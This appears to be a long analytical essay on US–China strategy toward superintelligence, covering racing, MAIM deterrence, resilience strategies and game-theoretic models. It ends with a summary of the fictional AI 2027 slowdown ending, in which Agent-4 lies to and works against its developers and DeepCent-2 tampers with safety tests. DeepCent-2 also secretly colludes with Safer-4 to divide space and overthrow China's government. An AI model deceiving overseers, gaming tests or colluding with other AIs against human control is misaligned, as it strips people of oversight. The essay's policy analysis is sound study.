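The government's actions are also ambiguous. It has loosened export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government isn't consistently racing. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach 2026) recounts that it has also authorised chip exports to Gulf states, although Aschenbrenner had warned against building data centres in dictatorships. These decisions make more sense if the government wants the world to buy American technology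 than if it expects a few months' lead in superintelligence to decide everything.

The largest difference from Aschenbrenner is the purpose of the lead. He wants to use part of it to work on safety and then use the rest to negotiate. Rendall and colleagues find that the administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A government that wanted only to be ahead would have no reason to use its lead in either way.

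### After the win

Aschenbrenner describes the lead as a way to survive a dangerous period, but it could last much longer. He proposes a settlement, enforced by American power, that would prevent rivals from developing the most dangerous technologies. *The Free World Must Prevail* sets no date after which other countries could catch up. The result would resemble RAND's New '90s, with a formal offer to China added.

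He models this offer on the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which countries gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. But the Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty behind that regime as a nuclear power and kept its arsenal, so it could defend itself if the Americans broke their word. In Aschenbrenner's settlement, China would depend on the goodwill of a country that could disarm it at any time. Barnett and Scher similarly ask how other countries could get redress if the side with sole control of AI broke an agreement. They suspect that binding commitments to share the benefits aren't technically feasible.

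The timing of the offer is also a problem, because China would have to decide whether to trust the American promise when attacking looked most attractive. Aschenbrenner wants to make the offer when China knows it can't win, partly to prevent a desperate attempt at sabotage. But he also expects a strong incentive to strike first during the short period before the lead becomes permanent.

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take control of the AI by 2027 or 2028. In *The Project*, another essay in the series, he predicts that the leading companies will "voluntarily" merge their efforts, Congress will spend trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. The companies might work for the government as defence contractors do, rather than being nationalised outright. The government would keep control of the military uses of superintelligence, while private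 companies could develop civilian uses once the world was stable.

He presents this mainly as a prediction, but he also thinks it's the best option available. Private control would let a chief executive command the most powerful weapon in the world, and perhaps overthrow the government with it. The American state at least has courts, a constitution, and generals who can refuse illegal orders. These have constrained the government's power for centuries, whereas he says the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

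The weak point is relying on generals to refuse illegal orders. Such an order fails if enough people refuse to carry it out, but Aschenbrenner himself explains, in his account of dictatorship, why robot soldiers would remove this obstacle. His reasoning applies to the United States as well as to China. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system powerful enough to dominate other countries would give the few people in control of it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. They suggest that the system would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a good soldier does. But someone would have to choose those principles, and a hurried, secret project would give the public little chance to help choose them.

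Others have doubts about who would hold this power. A writer in *Current Affairs* accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm a US government that the writer considers imperialist. Amodei himself is less confident than the phrase "eternal 1991" suggests. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it was "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems were mature enough to handle AI's power.

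Barnett and Scher look more closely at how a US national project would end. They list seven ways it could fail, in roughly chronological order:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or rogue states get hold of dangerous AI.
3. The race leads to war.
4. Progress stalls because of limits in hardware or software.
5. The AI is misaligned and humans lose control.
6. Superintelligence doesn't provide a decisive advantage, perhaps because nuclear deterrence still works.
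7. The government misuses the AI, or can't use it.

The final item covers opposite problems. Someone might use the AI to seize power, or leaders might fear this so much that they never use the AI. The measures needed to secure the world might also be too invasive to be politically possible. A project could therefore win the race and align its superintelligence but still fail to reach a good ending.

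Barnett and Scher think the project should ultimately aim to stabilise the world and give humanity time to reflect carefully on its future. They suggest that building a specific strategic capability might be safer than building a superintelligence and asking it for weapons. The United States might also persuade other countries without violence, by demonstrating what it could do, guaranteeing that it wouldn't attack, or convincing them that misaligned AI threatened everyone. They also ask whether propaganda and manipulation could be enough. Those methods might avoid bloodshed, but it would be hard to call the result legitimate.

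They leave open how much the winner would have to interfere in other countries, for example through AI-enabled surveillance, to prevent new threats. They would prefer the project to recognise the danger and switch to pursuing a global halt. Centralisation would make a halt easier because fewer developers would have to stop, but they expect the pressure of a race to make the decision harder.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

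Katzke and Futerman accept two of the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They conclude that anyone who believes both should be very reluctant to race.

If China expected an American project to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, it would have good reason to attack before the project was complete. It might launch a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States might keep the project secret, but its power consumption, supply chains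 and researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a close race, and the United States would not have the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety.

They also think a decisive advantage would make loss of control more likely. Such an advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, because slower progress would give other countries time to copy the AI or interfere. A sudden leap also gives researchers the least time to develop methods of control. The consequences of losing control would be worse too, because the system would, by assumption, be able to defeat the army of the country that built it.

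Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as developing AI mainly to reach AGI before others do. They describe five kinds of catastrophe that racing makes more likely: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving alignment would prevent only the first. Preventing the others also requires laws, political agreements and institutional changes, most of which take time and public debate.

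Racing would also undermine alignment research. Much of it consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, and such tests are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if a race doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaced it.

Critics of racing to AGI doubt that winning would bring as large an advantage as racers believe. A country with today's AI might be helpless against a superintelligence, but a country only slightly behind the leader might not be. Rivals could also steal the leading model or attack the data centres that run it. Even an intelligence explosion might not give anyone a decisive advantage, because it would increase the risk that no human controlled the result.

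Both pairs of researchers use game theory to express their conclusions. Each country can race or hold back, and its payoff depends on what the other does. The numbers below are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the risks and doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
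| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The top row shows the racers' view as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it, which is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in RAND's Corked Bottle. The second row includes their objections to that view. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does. But on these numbers, racing never leaves a country worse off than not racing, and it leaves the country better off if its rival races, so a nervous government would still race.

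Their case therefore depends on two other points. They argue that one country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race, so neither can treat the other's choice as fixed. They also mention, but set aside, the possibility that human extinction is much worse than domination by a rival. If it is, a race between two countries might be worse than holding back alone, which would change the result.

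The bottom row comes from Katzke and Futerman. In a trust dilemma, each country prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will, so inspections that make this belief reasonable could be enough to prevent a race. But the payoffs depend on what governments believe. A president who thought that China wouldn't dare to attack, and that the engineers had solved alignment, might prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, and would then be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

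Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote *Triple Risk*, with Matthew Rendall, so its agreement with *Against racing to AGI* isn't independent support. It argues that a race could end in defeat, war or loss of control. The three are less sure about war than Katzke and Futerman are. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it's hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and visible signs of an intelligence explosion might make leaders willing to do so again. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might think they would win.

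Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner's ending, saying he seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war. The United States would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that Washington would want a safety regime once it had won. This last assumption is the most damaging for anyone who supports a lead on safety grounds, because a lead would allow Washington to be cautious but wouldn't ensure that it was.

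### The best reply

Supporters of a lead can reply that an authoritarian victory is still as frightening as it was before the critics' arguments. A dictatorship with superintelligence might last as long as humanity does. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable, and Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable to Chinese or Russian dominance, provided that the United States stayed democratic. An American power grab would first have to overcome elections, courts and a free press. The Chinese Communist Party already governs without these constraints, so superintelligence would only have to make its existing rule permanent.

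Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, ending either in loss of control or in Chinese dominance. A government that considered these outcomes equally bad would build it. But if American restraint reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 per cent, the same government should hold back.

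Much therefore depends on how China would respond. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could provoke one. Stokes's mixed findings at CNAS are broadly consistent with this. This evidence favours trying restraint first, but a secret programme would leave few public signs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it were certain that its rival would race regardless.

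The example also treats extinction and foreign domination as equally bad. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. People who share his view would accept a much higher chance of Chinese dominance to avoid a small chance of extinction. Those who think permanent tyranny would be almost as bad as extinction would not accept as high a chance of Chinese dominance.

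A more moderate supporter could argue that the United States should keep its lead without racing. It could protect its models from theft and restrict exports of advanced chips, then use the extra time to develop AI more slowly. This is the most persuasive version of Aschenbrenner's argument, because it separates being ahead from going as fast as possible. Barnett and Scher, who oppose racing, say that measures like these would also help the world enforce a halt. But China might regard the restrictions as an attempt to strangle it, as in RAND's scenario of an approaching war, and the United States would still have to slow down when the time came.

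A lead could also be insurance in case an agreement failed. Rendall and colleagues accept that better algorithms will probably make it possible eventually to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Restricting large data centres would then no longer be enough, and democracies might need advanced AI to defend themselves. But *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University that calls on the "Free World" to win the race, also calls on it to avert the existential risks that any winner would still face.

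The fear of permanent authoritarian rule is a good reason to stop China from gaining a decisive advantage. It is a weaker reason for the United States to seek one, because China would also be unable to impose its system on the world if no country could dominate the others. The Communist Party might still use AI to make its rule in China permanent. Aschenbrenner's settlement wouldn't prevent that either, since it includes a promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

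## Deterrence and stability without a winner

Some strategists would call it a success if the United States and China both had advanced AI, neither could dominate the other, and they kept competing without a war. This is close to RAND's Cold War 2 scenario, which Pavel and colleagues counted among the futures that empower America's adversaries. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid conquest and war would judge that future more favorably, provided the dispute over Taiwan stayed peaceful.

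In this ending, both rivals survive and neither holds decisive power. It demands less than a lasting lead, and less than verified restraint, since neither side has to stop development or let inspectors in. But without an agreement, either government can upset the balance whenever it thinks it can escape the consequences. Strategists disagree about whether the balance should rest on the threat of an attack or the ability to survive one.

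### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal relies on threats. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Its central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, if a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds.

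Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Like Aschenbrenner, they think that a country with sole control of superintelligence might overcome even nuclear deterrence. In their example, an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, and Russia would be no safer if the Americans lost control of their system. Rivals therefore have a reason to interfere whether they expect a country to keep control of its system or lose it. A government that understands this should not bid for dominance, because it should expect rivals to wreck the attempt.

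The threat works only if AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they are, because data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, AI companies have poor security, and the supply of chips is fragile. Sabotage could begin covertly and escalate to open cyberattacks or physical strikes, which would give the target several chances to back down. Protecting a project against all this would take so much time and effort that it would fall behind its competitors.

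Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas states practising MAIM would act before the threat had fully developed. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that sabotage could deter a government even if it could never prove who was responsible, because expecting sabotage gives it a reason to hold back.

The strategy's other two parts are nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr describes the competitive part as making sure that others don't reach superintelligence first. This goal is hard to combine with a ban on bids for dominance, since anything that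 makes the United States more competitive might look to Beijing like part of a bid.

Once the standoff holds, Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to lead to agreements. Each government would have a reason to let the other see its projects, because the other might attack its data centres over a misunderstanding. The two sides would discuss what each found intolerable, and could later verify where chips were and use AI to help inspect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without some way to detect and stop cheating, and they think governments won't hurry to build that capability unless forced to.

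### Where is the red line?

A red line is a step that would trigger sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack. For AI, Hendrycks has suggested an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research without human help. This could set off an intelligence explosion.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and the first three concern red lines. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and its rival must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. MIRI doubts that a recursion meets these conditions. Once one began, outsiders might have very little time to respond. Companies would also approach it gradually, automating a little more of their research with each new model, so no single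 step would obviously justify an attack. A model designed for ordinary programming might turn out to be good at AI research, and engineers can make a model more capable after training, so foreign spies would have to notice changes that even the developers had not predicted.

MIRI also finds the plan circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

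Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if this one proved too late. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a similar estimate of the time China would have to notice an American intelligence explosion, but allows that a sudden breakthrough in algorithms could catch China unawares.

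The reply shows that vague threats can work, but the comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks. Everyone notices when a power grid goes down, whereas a recursion could run for weeks inside a data centre without any visible change from outside. A government would have to decide both whether a recursion was happening and whether it was bad enough to justify an attack.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily. But the standoff would then prevent advanced AI development altogether, and both countries would lose some of the economic and military benefits that the competitive part of the strategy is supposed to bring.

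### Would the threat cause a war?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warns that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each country would watch the other's AI projects with something close to paranoia, and could easily misread what it saw. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The threat of attack might also encourage a country to hurry, since it could prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence beforehand.

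Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War from becoming an open war. Neither side could gain by striking first under MAD, because the other could still retaliate after absorbing a nuclear strike, whereas MAIM relies on striking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM's critics blame it for dangers that superintelligence would create anyway, since poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if nobody had adopted the doctrine. They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is coercive, because they see the country seeking total dominance as the aggressor and its rivals as defending themselves. MAIM is meant to make this situation safer by adding warnings, talks and gradual escalation. But they acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects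 or stealing their models.

They are probably right that the fear would exist without the doctrine, since Katzke and Futerman predict similar attacks from racing alone, but an explicit threat still may not help. A government that had publicly promised to sabotage any recursion would have to act on uncertain evidence or reveal that it had been bluffing, while one that was only worried could wait for better information.

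Sabotage also may not deter a determined rival. Rehman and his co-authors argue that a country that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop. MIRI doubts that sabotage would destroy the project, because developers can return to an earlier version of a damaged model and saboteurs would find it hard to reach all the hardware. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected.

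MIRI's evidence includes two tabletop exercises, one of them based on *AI 2027*. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries without stopping either. MIRI admits this is a small sample. But if sabotage only causes delays, a government that expects superintelligence to bring world domination may accept the delays. Its rivals would then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

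Hendrycks and Khoja think few governments would persist despite such threats. If one did, they say, MAIM would still be useful. The government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones. These benefits are real, but they fall well short of preventing a bid for dominance.

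### Can a race be stable?

The five papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) differ on where the danger of a race comes from. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers.

Sarah Kreps blames uncertainty for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions. She fears a similar period before AGI, when governments can't tell how close their rivals are to building it. It might therefore be safer to get through this period quickly, as long as each side can observe signs of the other's progress, such as test results and the size of training runs. AGI could then help keep the peace, for example by simulating the effects of sanctions or a blockade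 and warning leaders how an adversary would interpret them.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks the speed itself is dangerous because it tempts developers to cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage notes that companies sometimes held finished models back for many months. By 2025, they typically reported only days or weeks of external testing.

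Part of this disagreement comes from different timelines. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. A race that Kreps considered fast could be slower than the one Brundage fears. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and she concedes that a country might put itself at a disadvantage by being open while its rival kept secrets. A fast, secret race would be dangerous by either argument.

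James Fearon doubts that AGI will end nuclear deterrence. A strike meant to disarm a nuclear power would have to work the first time, because nobody can test it under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, unpredictable movements and isolated computers. A LawAI commentary similarly calls nuclear deterrence, rather than AGI, the most important element of the AGI race. If this is right, a country could fall behind in AI without being at its rival's mercy, and a rivalry without a winner might not need MAIM. Fearon worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and a balance between Washington and Beijing wouldn't deter them.

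Nuclear weapons also wouldn't stop one country from growing much richer than the other. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* contrasts two views of an early lead in AGI. Rivals might erode the lead by investing and copying, as they have with earlier technologies, or the leader might make it permanent. If it became permanent, one country could win economically even while the military balance held.

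Karl Mueller, who also co-wrote the RAND critique of MAIM, points out that a government might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible. Mueller describes three ways to discourage such an attack: making it likely to fail, threatening to punish it, and making peace look more attractive by offering transparency or shared technology. Threatening punishment is especially hard when the attack is covert, because the victim may not know who did it.

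Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think traditional arms control would be unsuitable for military AI. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see each country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies would join because governments might pay more for compliant systems and exclude other firms from lucrative markets. Rival states would keep arming but would know more about what the other side was building.

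### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller build the AGI Rideout strategy around Mueller's idea of making attacks fail. In nuclear strategy, "riding out" an attack means absorbing it while keeping the ability to respond, so leaders don't have to launch their own missiles at the first alarm. Under their strategy, the United States would ride out the whole transition to AGI, including any conflicts AI might fuel and any new weapons it might give US adversaries.

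Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to protect its "AI ecosystem", the companies, people and machines that produce its AI, so that an attack or crisis doesn't disrupt its technological progress. They also want it to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, which could change quickly. They aren't trying to win the AI race or slow it down. In their view, the United States succeeds if it avoids strategic disaster and its leaders keep as many long-term options as possible in a world with advanced AI.

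This standard doesn't depend on who reaches AGI first. If China got there a year before the United States but couldn't use its lead to defeat or coerce the United States, the strategy would not have failed. But the standard concerns only American safety and options, and a world dominated by the United States would also meet it.

The main practical difference from MAIM concerns data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and they warn that drastic efforts to protect them could look like an escalation. Plan A, the verified deal in *AI 2040*, also relies on vulnerable data centres, but by agreement. If both countries' AI projects could survive an attack, neither country would gain much by attacking, but neither could stop the other from building superintelligence. Vulnerable projects would let each country stop the other, but both would have to worry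 about a sudden attack.

Mazarr also prefers resilience. In his "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its infrastructure and society against many kinds of AI-related harm. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, and much earlier in some fields than in others, so neither country would face a single moment when it had to attack or give in. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual.

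Much of the argument depends on this expectation. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post about the Rideout paper, objects that self-improving AI could pull ahead so fast that riding out the transition would only delay irrelevance. The blogger also suggests that Beijing might see hardened American data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr would reply to the first objection by pointing out that scientific discoveries need testing and new products need factories, so even a sudden advance in AI could take years to become a real-world advantage. That seems plausible for missile defences but much less so for cyberweapons, which are software.

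Resilience can also help a country compete. The generators and spare chips that could help it survive a standoff could also help it win a long race. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, recommends resilience as a core part of a competitive national strategy.

### When shared risk makes cooperation rational

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the same rivalry. Root starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Root then adds new "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate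 by letting them punish cheating later.

The result changes when Root adds dangers that both countries share and that accumulate over time, such as misaligned AI, misuse, and the spread of dangerous capabilities. These shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that each country that chooses sabotage adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would lower both countries' scores by 30 points. Each decision to sabotage then lowers both scores by 1.5 points on average. The table shows one country's expected score.

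| | Both cooperate | Sabotage alone | Both sabotage | Cooperate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared risk | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Catastrophe costs 30 | 3 | 2.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Catastrophe costs 50 | 3 | 1.5 | −3 | −2.5 |

Without the shared risk, sabotage is always the better choice. When the loss from the catastrophe is 30, the countries are in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, and each should cooperate only if it expects the other to. When the loss is 50, each should cooperate whatever its rival does. With these numbers, cooperation becomes possible once the loss exceeds 20 and stops depending on trust once it exceeds 40.

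The risk of catastrophe affects a country's choice only if that choice changes the risk. If its leaders thought the catastrophe was equally likely whatever they did, the danger would lower the score of every option by the same amount, and they would still choose sabotage. Scientists might therefore convince both governments that AI is extremely dangerous without changing what either does. They would also have to convince each government that its own restraint would lower the risk.

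Root's model also shows why "stable" can be misleading. Mutual sabotage is stable in the game theorist's sense, since neither country can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Hendrycks and Khoja want a stability in which the threat of sabotage is convincing enough that nobody has to carry it out. The players in MIRI's exercises ended up closer to Root's version, with constant sabotage and continuing AI development.

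### An ending or a way of buying time?

Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will prevent destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify more reliably. That shift would bring the rivals close to verified restraint, but it would leave open whether anyone should eventually build superintelligence, how they would align it, and who would oversee it.

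They answer that any agreement on such questions needs enforcement, and that deterrence can provide it. Putting deterrence first is reasonable, since two governments that can't check each other's data centres are unlikely to agree on a joint plan for superintelligence. But deterrence isn't a plan for alignment. A standoff could give researchers more time, but it wouldn't require either government to fund their work or wait for the results.

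Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy aims to leave the United States able to choose later, but it doesn't gain time in the same way, because they don't want to restrict the pace of progress. The strategy makes sense if the main danger is a rival's attack, but less so if it is an American AI that escapes control. A network of dispersed, well-protected data centres would be harder for China to destroy, and might also be harder for Americans to shut down. Mazarr includes alignment and control in his resilience programme, but he doesn't say how much of either a country should have before it builds superintelligence.

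A supporter of deterrence could reply that nobody had a final plan for nuclear weapons either. MAD lasted for decades, and during that time the Soviet Union changed and then collapsed. But superintelligence, unlike a nuclear warhead, could become easier to build in secret each year. If it eventually runs on widely available hardware, as Rendall and colleagues expect, rivals will have no large data centres to watch or threaten, and many more countries and companies could try to gain dominance. A standoff based on sabotage would have to produce an agreement before then.

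## AI 2027: the slowdown ending

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that a standoff between the United States and China will lead to agreements. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a standoff leads to a treaty, but two superintelligences design it to hide a private bargain. About two years later, they bring down the Chinese government. The story is probably the best-known attempt by safety forecasters to imagine humans surviving superintelligence. It ends in a more complete American victory than Aschenbrenner's settlement, in which the United States would promise to stay out of China's affairs.

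### The vote in October 2027

The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human and controls much of the company's daily work. Researchers find signs that it is working against them, and a whistleblower gives their memo to the *New York Times*. The White House, already nervous about the speed of progress and OpenBrain's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

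The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. To slow down and stay ahead, the United States would have to sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty, and both seem extreme.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself and wins the trust of the US government. In 2030, an AI designed jointly by the American and Chinese systems wipes out humanity with biological weapons, then colonises space.

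In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead of 6–4 to continue. The members have the same evidence in both endings, so two changed votes make the difference between extinction and survival. Public anger after the leak and the members' own fears decide the vote. European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China are all demanding a pause, but the committee's decision binds only OpenBrain, and DeepCent carries on.

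OpenBrain's researchers catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. They replace it with a series of models called Safer, beginning with one whose reasoning they can read. Each model helps them align the next, and Safer-4 reaches superintelligence in April 2028.

The vote to slow down therefore delays superintelligence by only about four months, since the race would have produced it by the end of 2027, according to the summary of AI 2027. Once Safer-4 exists, some of the alignment researchers beg for more time because they can no longer keep up with its work. They don't get more time, because DeepCent is close behind.

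### One American project

OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down. It spends October training a weaker model than its September one, and by December DeepCent's AI is about as capable as OpenBrain's. Meanwhile, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to regain the lead. The President closes the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sells OpenBrain most of their compute. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share.

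The other companies could fight the merger in court, but in the story they accept token payments because their leaders get places in the merged project. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules.

Aschenbrenner wanted the leading country to use part of its lead to work on safety. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses all of its lead this way and regains it with its competitors' chips. Taking over those chips makes the slowdown feasible, but it also leaves the country with a single AGI project and at most 20 people in charge of it, which creates the danger of a power grab.

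Some committee members fantasise about taking over the world. *AI 2027* describes how a small group could secretly change the Spec so that the AIs were loyal to them, wait until the government and the army depended on those AIs, and then take control. Nobody tries, because some members have scruples and others fear that their allies, or the AIs, would betray them. It's also harder to hide such a loyalty in a model whose reasoning other people can read.

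The committee also lets all its members read the records of each other's conversations with the AI. This safeguard protects the members from each other, but it doesn't let Congress, the courts or the public see what the committee is doing.

### Two chances to make a deal

In December 2027, China's leaders fear that America's advantage in compute will soon give it a lead they can't overcome. They want both countries to slow down, and they are considering war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international research project, and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

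The technology for checking such an agreement is nearly ready. Appendix S of *AI 2027* lists turning the chips off, espionage, AI lie detectors, and devices that report what each chip is doing. The AIs in the story are confident that the reporting devices could work if each country helped to design them and watched the other install them. Each government would assume that its rival had hidden some data centres, but these would matter less than it seems because AI research needs so much compute. A hidden cluster with 5 per cent of the original compute could do research only about 5 per cent as fast.

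The talks fail anyway. Neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither fully believes its engineers when they say the checks would work. The United States tightens its export controls and requires tracking devices in all chips. It is also attacking DeepCent's computers, which slows the Chinese project by about 25 per cent at first and later by 40 per cent.

China's leaders suspect that their own AI is misaligned, as Agent-4 was, but they can't stop to fix it without falling further behind. They choose a quick method that everyone present finds promising, but it doesn't work. The pressure that keeps the United States ahead therefore also helps to produce a misaligned superintelligence in China.

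The other chance comes in February 2028. Safer-3, which is better than top human experts at nearly every intellectual task, gives the President three options. The United States can hold back and let China overtake it, race until it is strong enough to crush China, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. Safer-3 isn't certain that humans would keep control of its successors, and it thinks it could reduce this risk with the extra time a deal would provide.

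The President chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". The President reasons that China might not go to war, and that if it does, the two countries can probably make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

The President accepts a risk of nuclear war to avoid a compromise, which is an odd choice in an ending named after a slowdown. The decision turns out well in the story. China makes vague threats but never attacks, the same assumption that Rendall and colleagues criticised in Aschenbrenner's ending.

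### The treaty and the bargain behind it

By June 2028, both countries have superhuman AI and are building robots for their factories and armies. American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent's latest model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned. They offer to prove it if China gives them access to the model, but the Chinese leaders suspect a trick and agree only to run tests, designed by Safer-4, on their own computers. The tests find nothing wrong, perhaps because DeepCent-2 has tampered with them.

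In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits that it doesn't care about China at all. It wants compute, power and interesting research problems, and it regards the Chinese population as a nuisance. The two AIs divide the resources of outer space according to their relative strength, so Safer-4 gets most of them. DeepCent-2 lets Safer-4 do almost whatever it likes on Earth. It will even help to replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state in exchange for a few per cent more of space.

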